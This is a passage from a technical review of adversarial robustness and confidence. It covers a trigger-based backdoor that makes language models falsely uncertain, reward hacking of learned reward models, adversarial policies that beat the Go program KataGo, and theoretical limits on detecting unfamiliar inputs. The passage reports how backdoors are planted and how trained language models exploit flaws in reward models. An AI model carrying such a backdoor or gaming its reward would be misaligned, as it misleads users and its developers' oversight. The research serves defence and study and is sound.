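$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[U\,\Vert\,P(\text{answers}\mid\text{question with trigger})\big] + \text{cross-entropy on the model's original answers}$$

Here U gives every option the same probability. Outlier exposure uses the same target to make a classifier unsure about unfamiliar images, whereas the backdoor makes a model unsure about questions it can answer. Suppose a model gives one of six options a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.02 each. If the trigger changes these to 0.20 and 0.16, the model still chooses the same answer, but the entropy rises from 0.49 to 1.79, almost the maximum.

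The trigger could be a short inserted string, a slightly different phrase before the answer, or a change of writing style. The inserted string succeeded on every test question for three models and on 97.2 per cent for the fourth, Yi-34B. Any increase in uncertainty, however small, counted as success. When the researchers moved from general to biomedical questions, the success rate fell to 57.2 per cent for Mistral-7B but stayed high for the other three.

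Of three defences tested on Mistral-7B, further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100 per cent. Removing words that made the prompt less probable lowered it to 98 per cent, and setting the smallest 20 per cent of the model's weights to zero lowered it to 76.8 per cent.

This attack requires much more access than changing a prompt. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) classifies it as a fine-tuning attack by someone with partial knowledge of the system. The attacker in these experiments also chose the training loss, so the results don't show that slipping altered examples into someone else's training data would be enough. Zeng, Jin and colleagues tested only the uniform target, which makes the model underconfident. In principle, a target that concentrates probability on one answer could produce false confidence instead.

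### Training for stable confidence

Hiremath and Hiremath propose a training method that penalises a language model when rewording changes its predictions more than its uncertainty would justify. For an input x, the penalty is the positive part of

$$S(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

where H is the entropy of the model's predictions and S is the average difference between its predictions for x and for random rewordings of x. The model can lower the penalty by giving more consistent predictions or by becoming less certain.

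Averaging over random rewordings is data augmentation and does not search for the worst case. Suppose nine of ten rewordings leave the predictions unchanged and the tenth shifts them by 2.0. The average shift is 0.2, but an attacker would choose the tenth. Hiremath and Hiremath's proof does not establish their claim that the penalty also limits the worst-case risk, because it replaces the largest shift with the average, which can be much smaller.

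*NOVA* (2026) aims to calibrate verbal confidence in systems that retrieve documents. It creates misleading documents by prompting a language model to write five plausible passages that contradict the correct answer. That model receives the question and the correct answer, but no information about which passage would raise the target model's confidence most, so this method too produces varied examples without searching for the worst one.

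Neither method therefore attacks the current language model's confidence at every training step, as ACET does with image classifiers. One obstacle is the amount of computation this would take. ACET can use the gradient to decide how to change the pixels, whereas Obadinma and Zhu's attacks have to generate a new reply for every change they try, and their random word changes took about nine attempts on average even when they succeeded.

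## What happens when the adversary is itself a trained model?

An adversary can be a model that produces its own inputs, whereas an attacker who alters a photograph can change it only within a set limit, called a perturbation budget. Reinforcement learning scores each output of this model, known as a policy, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This training requires only the scores, not the target's gradients, and no perturbation budget keeps the policy's outputs close to familiar data.

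Researchers have studied trained adversaries that target reward models, which score the responses of language models, and programs that play the board game Go. A response has some true quality and a Go position favours one player, so these inputs have a correct score, unlike a house number shown to an animal classifier. They can still be so unlike the training data that the target has no good basis for its score.

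### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses, with a label for the one that people preferred. If the model scores two responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so a lead of 2 means 0.88. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a language model to raise this score, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. A high score on a bad response acts like false confidence, because training reinforces the response.

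In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe how true quality usually improves for a while during this training and then declines, while the learned score keeps rising. To track this without constant human ratings, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. They also used it to label the data for much smaller reward models, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

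"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested ensembles of five reward models as a safeguard, combining their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models score a response 1 and the fifth wrongly scores it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0. If all five models score another response 1.5, the mean favours the first response and the two more cautious rules favour the second.

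In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, while using the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which considerably lowered the final quality.

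Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five separately pretrained language models. Models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but two from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one. When ensembles of the largest models picked the best summaries, a larger reward model preferred the choice of the ensemble with different pretraining runs to the original language model's summary in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 87.3 per cent for the shared-pretraining ensemble and 85.3 per cent for a single model.

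### Errors that every model shares

Even the more varied ensembles did not stop the language model from exploiting some features of the text. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with only about 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries instead became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so disagreement between the models did not reveal the exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near a decision boundary, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

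Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error shared by every model. Apart from fixed offsets, each model's score is the true quality q plus an error $e_j$. Adding any amount h to q and subtracting it from every error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, five scores of 3 could mean a quality of 3 with no errors, or a quality of 0 with an error of 3 in every model. Only outside evidence, such as a human rating, can distinguish these cases.

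Adding more models removes only the errors that they do not share. If each of J models has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, five models give 0.60σ² and fifty give 0.51σ². The variance never falls below 0.50σ², however many models the developer adds.

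### Training against a policy that seeks disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to find bad responses that a target reward model overrates, then teach a new reward model to score them low. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to judge which responses are probably bad. Let $R_1$ be the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversarial policy receives the reward

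$$R_{adv} = \begin{cases} R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

T is the average score that the target gives to the original language model's responses to the same prompt. The constant C makes any response below that average worse than any response above it. One round runs as follows:

1. Train the policy with this reward and collect the responses it writes along the way.
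2. Keep those that the target scores above T and on which the disagreement, $R_1-\lambda R_2$, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary response as the better one.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
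5. Attack the new model in the same way.

The weight λ, which was between 8 and 12, matters because two models can give a good response different scores. Scores of 4 and 1 differ by as much as scores of 1 and −2, but only the second pair suggests a bad response. With λ = 10, the policy's reward is 4 − 10 × 1 = −6 for the first response and 1 − 10 × (−2) = 21 for the second. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate on a strict measure fell from 93 to 16 per cent.

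The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. It produced responses that the target model scored higher than ordinary ones. Human annotators preferred the ordinary response in 100 per cent of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79 per cent for the 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation.

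Retraining made RLHF more stable. Language models trained with the new reward models kept improving on their starting point, as judged by other models, for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. In the experiments with a simulated true reward, peak quality during training rose only slightly. The whole procedure took 672 hours of computation on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks.

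### What disagreement misses

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM cannot find a bad response that both reward models overrate. The reward trains the policy to avoid such responses. If both models score a worthless answer 4, the policy receives a reward of 4 − 40 = −36, far less than for an answer on which they disagree. The filter would also reject the answer, keeping it out of the new training data.

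*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) measures how large this gap can be. It trains two language models against an ensemble of five preference models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The first language model writes a response that should leave little room for disagreement, and the second sees it and writes an alternative that should cause as much disagreement as possible. A separate language model supplies the correct preferences for the evaluation.

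On ordinary held-out pairs, the ensemble was wrong 24.3 per cent of the time, and 40.6 per cent of the time on the tenth with the most disagreement. Disagreement separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of only 0.67. Formenti and colleagues then set a threshold that flags the tenth of the untrained policies' pairs with the most disagreement:

| Pairs written by | Ensemble wrong | Wrong and flagged | Share of errors flagged |
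|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policies | 34.3% | 4.4% | 13% |
| Trained policies | 19.4% | 9.6% | 49% |

A random tenth of the untrained policies' pairs would contain 10 per cent of the errors, so disagreement did little better than chance there. The trained policies found more than twice as many flagged errors, but produced fewer errors overall, and half of their errors went unflagged. Formenti and colleagues did not test whether retraining the ensemble on the errors would make it more robust.

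Other searches do not need the reward models in an ensemble to disagree. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) trains a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write worse responses. A reward model then guides its choice of words towards high scores. This method could in principle find responses that a whole ensemble overrates, provided that the reversed training keeps the responses bad.

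*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses text that is obviously bad. A language model writes a response, a fixed random substitution replaces nearly every token, and the reward model scores the resulting nonsense. That score is the reward for training the language model. Against a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, the gibberish scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5, and all 800 test responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model gave ordinary nonsense low scores, and the high scores came from the training. A language model in normal RLHF is unlikely to produce this kind of text, because the penalty keeps it near its original writing. Still, the result shows that text very unlike Adv-RM's readable attacks can also score highly.

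Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on altered text instead of on a policy's responses. They combined typos and word swaps, token swaps chosen by gradient, small shifts in the model's internal representation of each token, and inserted sentences. In their tests, an attacker could make up to 512 edits to a rejected response to raise its score above that of the preferred response. The combined training lowered the success rate of simple edits from 93 to 63 per cent and of gradient-guided swaps from 95 to 65 per cent. Swaps proposed by a language model, which the training left out, succeeded 97 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent.

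The retrained models nevertheless helped in RLHF. A language-model judge preferred the responses obtained with them in about 46 per cent of comparisons. It preferred those obtained with the ordinary reward model in 39 to 43 per cent, and the rest were ties. Tamber and colleagues stress that none of their methods made a model fully robust to any of the attacks.

### False confidence in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates the probability of winning from each position, which is a measure of its confidence. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations, using anywhere from one to millions of search steps, called visits.

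In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries by playing them against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hard-coded rule against early passes stopped this attack in all 1,000 test games.

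Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and obtained a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72 per cent at 10 million visits. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits.

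During most of these lost games, KataGo's estimated probability of winning was above 99 per cent. It often fell sharply only one move before the capture, so a rule that called in a human when confidence dropped would have done so too late. Training rewarded the adversary for winning, not for making KataGo confident, so the false confidence was a side effect, as it is in attacks on image labels.

### Three defences and their new opponents

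KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost almost every game. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two new defences, training new adversaries against each one. The table shows how often adversaries won and how much computation their training took as a share of KataGo's.

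| Defence | KataGo's visits | Adversary | Computation | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | New "gift" attack | 6% | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | 56% |
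| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | New ring attack | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | Ninth-round adversary | 26% | 42% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a situation where the rule against repeating a position prevents it from recapturing. It does this even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

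In each round of the repeated training, Tseng and colleagues first trained KataGo on a mixture of games, 18 per cent against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all nine adversaries it had practised against, losing only a few per cent of games. The adversary trained at the end of the ninth round still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack. It found a variant of that attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

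The defence made some attacks fail when KataGo searched more. It also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended program won 66 per cent of games against it with equal search.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer. They had to train this program from scratch, and it received much less training than KataGo, which explains the 467 per cent in the table. The program was still defeated, so convolution cannot be the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play. They also cite a concurrent study in which a network combining the two designs was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

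### What retraining repaired

In both settings, retraining worked well against the failures included in it. Adv-RM's attack stopped succeeding after two rounds of retraining, and KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had practised against. The Go experiments also tested the defended program against adversaries with a different starting point or more training, and these still won.

Tseng and colleagues also show why a failed attack is a poor signal to stop adversarial training. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat, which could have suggested that the defence was complete. But the ninth-round adversary beat all of those versions, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Bukharin and colleagues stopped when their own attack failed, and did not report testing the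 retrained reward models against a different kind of trained adversary.

Errors are also easier to detect in Go than in reward models. The rules decide who won, so the result of a game exposes KataGo's error even if every version of the program would have made it. A reward model's errors can be detected only with human ratings or a substitute, such as disagreement between models, which misses errors the models share.

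A reward model, however, may not have to withstand an unlimited search. A Go opponent can keep training until it wins, but developers choose when to end RLHF and how strongly to penalise departures from the original model, so two or three times as many useful steps is a real gain. Over the nine rounds, the defender used 18 times as much computation to train the adversaries as to train KataGo to beat them.

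## What can adversarial training not fix?

Developers can strengthen adversarial training with better attacks and more rounds, but some limits would remain even if the attack at every training step were perfect. These limits follow from mathematical arguments, each of which rests on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

### Unfamiliar inputs missing from training

Training uses one distribution of outliers, but a deployed model can receive any kind of unfamiliar input. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that training on outliers works only when they closely resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model meets in use, and that they usually don't. The Go program KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against but still lost to new ones.

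Fang, Li and colleagues studied the extreme case in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Their learner trains only on in-distribution examples, then must recognise OOD inputs from any source in a given set. They call the problem learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest its type of model can achieve, at a rate that holds for every source in the set.

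Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if they can come from any source, because some sources overlap with the familiar data. Suppose the same blurred photograph can occur as either a familiar or an unfamiliar input. A detector should accept it only if unfamiliar inputs are rare enough, but the training data contain no information about how common they will be.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn the problem only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a learner could accept the inputs it had seen in training and reject all others, and with enough examples hardly any familiar input would be new. The number of possible digital images is finite, since each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has 256 levels. But that number has about 7,400 digits, so this learner would reject practically every new photograph.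 A longer version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

The best reply is that real data may have more structure than these theorems assume. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and OOD inputs is not enough, even with no restriction on the type of model, and then show which extra conditions help. If every OOD input lies more than a distance τ from every possible familiar input, a learner can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the number of examples grows. Sufficiently smooth probability densities can replace the requirement of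 a gap between familiar and OOD inputs.

The same method also works against an attacker who moves each OOD input by at most ε, as long as ε < τ. The attack leaves a gap of at least τ − ε, so the method can use a smaller radius.

If the familiar data also fit in a region of limited size, the same number of examples is enough for every source, but that number can be enormous. In a ten-dimensional cube, a grid with ten examples along each side contains ten billion. It is also unknown whether a useful gap separates similar kinds of photograph. Fang and colleagues suspect that some near-OOD tasks involve overlap, and leave open whether such tasks are learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark data have favourable properties and the test inputs are average cases. Those results may not hold against an attacker, who looks for the worst case.

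### The space between the training points

With a budget of 8/255, a training attack searches a box around each outlier that is 16/255, or about 0.063, wide in each of 3,072 directions. The box fills this fraction of the space of possible images:

$$\left(\frac{16}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-3694}$$

Boxes around all 80 million pictures in Tiny Images would together fill less than $10^{-3685}$ of the space of possible images. Even with the budget of 0.3 that Hein and colleagues used for noise, each box fills less than $10^{-681}$ of it. Low confidence throughout these boxes does not imply low confidence anywhere else.

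This estimate overstates the practical problem, because almost all possible images look like static. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider only the neighbourhood of realistic data. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions inside a space with d dimensions, and that an attacker can move any point on the surface by up to epsilon. If V is the size of the surface, balls of radius epsilon around N training points cover at most about this share of the region the attacker can reach:

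$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{N\,\epsilon^k}{V}$$

Suppose the training points lie on a flat surface with k = 10 and d = 3,072, in a grid just dense enough for the balls around them to cover the whole surface. The balls still cover less than $4\times10^{-12}$ of the region within epsilon of the surface. In so many dimensions, nearly all of that region is almost epsilon away from the surface, and a point that far out is inside a ball only if a training point lies almost directly beneath it.

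Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about protecting class labels, but its volume calculation applies equally to balls around outliers. The calculation measures how much of the space the training attack could reach, but not how the model behaves elsewhere. The conclusion that adversarial training needs unrealistic amounts of data assumes that the model may do anything outside the balls.

Some models extend what they learn beyond the balls around training points. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this by giving each input the label of the closest training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for two parallel flat surfaces of dimension k, a method with guarantees only inside the balls needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier to be equally robust. When k = 10, that is 32 times as many. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*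 (2019) proposes replacing the balls with Voronoi cells. The cell of a training point contains everything closer to it than to any other training point, so the cells leave no space between them.

Neural networks can generalise beyond the perturbation balls used in training, but not reliably. For example, ACET gives high confidence on nearly white images. Certificates don't guarantee behaviour outside the balls either, since each covers only small perturbations of one input.

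### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs too close together

Suppose an input is a single number. A familiar input is at 0.40, an unfamiliar one is at 0.50, and an attacker can move either by up to 0.06. A robust detector must accept everything from 0.34 to 0.46 and reject everything from 0.44 to 0.56. No detector can do both, because the two ranges overlap between 0.44 and 0.46.

The same conflict arises in any number of dimensions whenever a familiar and an unfamiliar input lie within twice the attacker's budget of each other. An attacker who can alter both inputs can make them identical, so no scoring function, however well trained, can rank them correctly.

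Training can only produce a compromise. With ten classes and equal weight on both inputs, the best confidence in the overlap is 0.55, the same as for an image equally common among familiar data and outliers. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 then keeps the unfamiliar input out but lets an attacker get the familiar one rejected, while a threshold of 0.5 lets the attacker get the unfamiliar input accepted.

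Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrate the tension with a small network that separates familiar from unfamiliar points in a plane. When they attacked only the unfamiliar points during training, the network's boundary tightened around the familiar points, so smaller changes could push those points across it. When they attacked both groups, the boundary moved outward only where no unfamiliar points were nearby.

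Developers can reduce the conflict by protecting only one kind of input. Meinke and colleagues require robustness only for unfamiliar inputs, so a familiar and an unfamiliar input need to be only one budget apart. In the example, a detector that accepts everything below 0.44 and rejects the rest handles both original inputs correctly and withstands every attack on the unfamiliar one. An attacker can still move the familiar input to 0.45 and have it rejected.

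At the usual budget for photographs, the conflict is probably rare. It requires two images that differ by no more than 16/255 in each of their 3,072 values, and separately taken photographs nearly always differ by more than that somewhere. Larger budgets can make the conflict common. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) points to a detector for MNIST digits whose developers reported robustness to changes with a Euclidean length of 8.9. This is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one into the other.

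### Detection is not an easier problem

Tramèr proves that recognising an altered image is as hard as classifying it correctly, ignoring the computation required and up to a factor of two in the size of the alteration allowed. Many researchers have assumed that recognising it is easier.

The proof concerns familiar images with correct labels. It calls a detector robust for an image if the detector classifies the original correctly and, for every change of size up to epsilon, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes of size up to ε/2:

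1. Run the detector on the image, and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts.
3. Return the label of the image found.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original image, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is within ε of the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label of the image found must be correct.

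For a neural network, the search in step 2 is intractable, so the method does not produce a practical classifier, though it needs no extra training data. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier's label changes within ε/2 of it.

Researchers can use the theorem to check claimed breakthroughs. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported that a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 4.0 missed at most 19 per cent of attacks and wrongly rejected at most 20 per cent of ordinary images, and that 5 per cent of ordinary images received a wrong label. Even if these errors never coincide, the detector handles at least 56 per cent of images correctly under attack. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56 per cent accuracy at a budget of 2.0, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only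 10 per cent at that budget.

Tramèr made the same comparison for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best then known. None of the 12 papers claimed this advance. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that did not target the detector, and other researchers later broke a number of these defences. Certified results fit the theorem much better. The best certified classifier had 39 per cent accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37 per cent at 8/255.

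The check cannot disprove a claim, because unlimited computation might make robust classification easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely with current methods. Adversarially trained models can already classify all the attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, which suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computation.

The theorem matters only indirectly for false confidence on unfamiliar inputs. An altered image of a house number has no correct label for the classifier to recover, so robust out-of-distribution detection could still be easier than robust classification. The limit does apply to systems that use uncertainty to catch altered familiar images.

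### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

The strongest positive result sets no limit on how much an attacker can change an input. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker replace any number of test inputs with anything. The attacker knows the training data, the trained classifier and the learning algorithm. The learner may abstain, and it receives the whole unlabeled test set before choosing which inputs to reject.

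The learner needs both the option to abstain and access to the test set. If the training data cover only one small region, the learner can avoid errors elsewhere only by abstaining. If an attacker finds one input that gets a wrong answer past a filter fixed in advance, the filter will also accept thousands of copies of it, whereas a learner with access to the test set can detect the cluster.

The algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that some rule in a known class gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every input. It works as follows:

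1. Choose a rule from the class that fits the training data.
2. Among the other rules that fit the training data, find the one that disagrees with the first on the most remaining test inputs.
3. If the disagreement exceeds a set share of the test set, reject every input on which the two rules differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with the first rule.

Suppose the correct rule answers "yes" inside some interval on a line. The training answers are "yes" from 3 to 6 and "no" below 1 and above 9, and Rejectron first chooses the interval from 3 to 6 as its rule. If an attacker places many test inputs at 7, Rejectron finds that the interval from 3 to 8 fits the training data equally well but gives the opposite answer at 7, so it rejects those inputs.

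The correct rule also fits the training data, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. If the first rule were wrong on too many of the remaining inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the algorithm would continue. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects ordinary test inputs, which come from the same source as the training data.

With n training inputs and n test inputs, the share of wrong answers and the share of unaltered inputs rejected are both at most

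$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 6 per cent.

Protection against arbitrary inputs requires far more data than ordinary learning. With a VC dimension d of 10, reaching an error of 1 per cent takes about 1,000 examples in ordinary learning and about 100,000 with this protection, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid needing this extra data, and that the test set must be similarly large. With 50,000 training images, the formula gives no useful limit on the error once d exceeds about 1,500, and d is far larger than that for deep networks with millions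 of weights.

The method also assumes a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule for any labelled dataset, which training a neural network only approximates. If even the best rule is wrong 2 per cent of the time, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates stay below 5 per cent. The correct rule must cover unfamiliar inputs too. This is impossible if a classifier has to choose between ten kinds of object and is shown a house number, because none of the choices is correct. A yes-or-no question such as "Does this image show an airplane?" still has a correct answer.

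The guarantee limits only the error rate. A limit of 6 per cent on 100,000 inputs still allows 6,000 wrong answers, which offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one image to pass. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many altered inputs the learner rejects. If none of the test inputs resemble the training data, the learner may have to reject them all.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of this method on handwritten letters. They trained a second model to distinguish training images from test images, and rejected those that clearly belonged to the test set. In one test set, half the images were almost identical copies of a few that the classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without seeing the test set, rejected only 24 per cent of it. The simple version had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters. The method needs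 a batch of test images, so it suits a daily check of uploaded images but not a self-driving car, which must respond to each road sign immediately.
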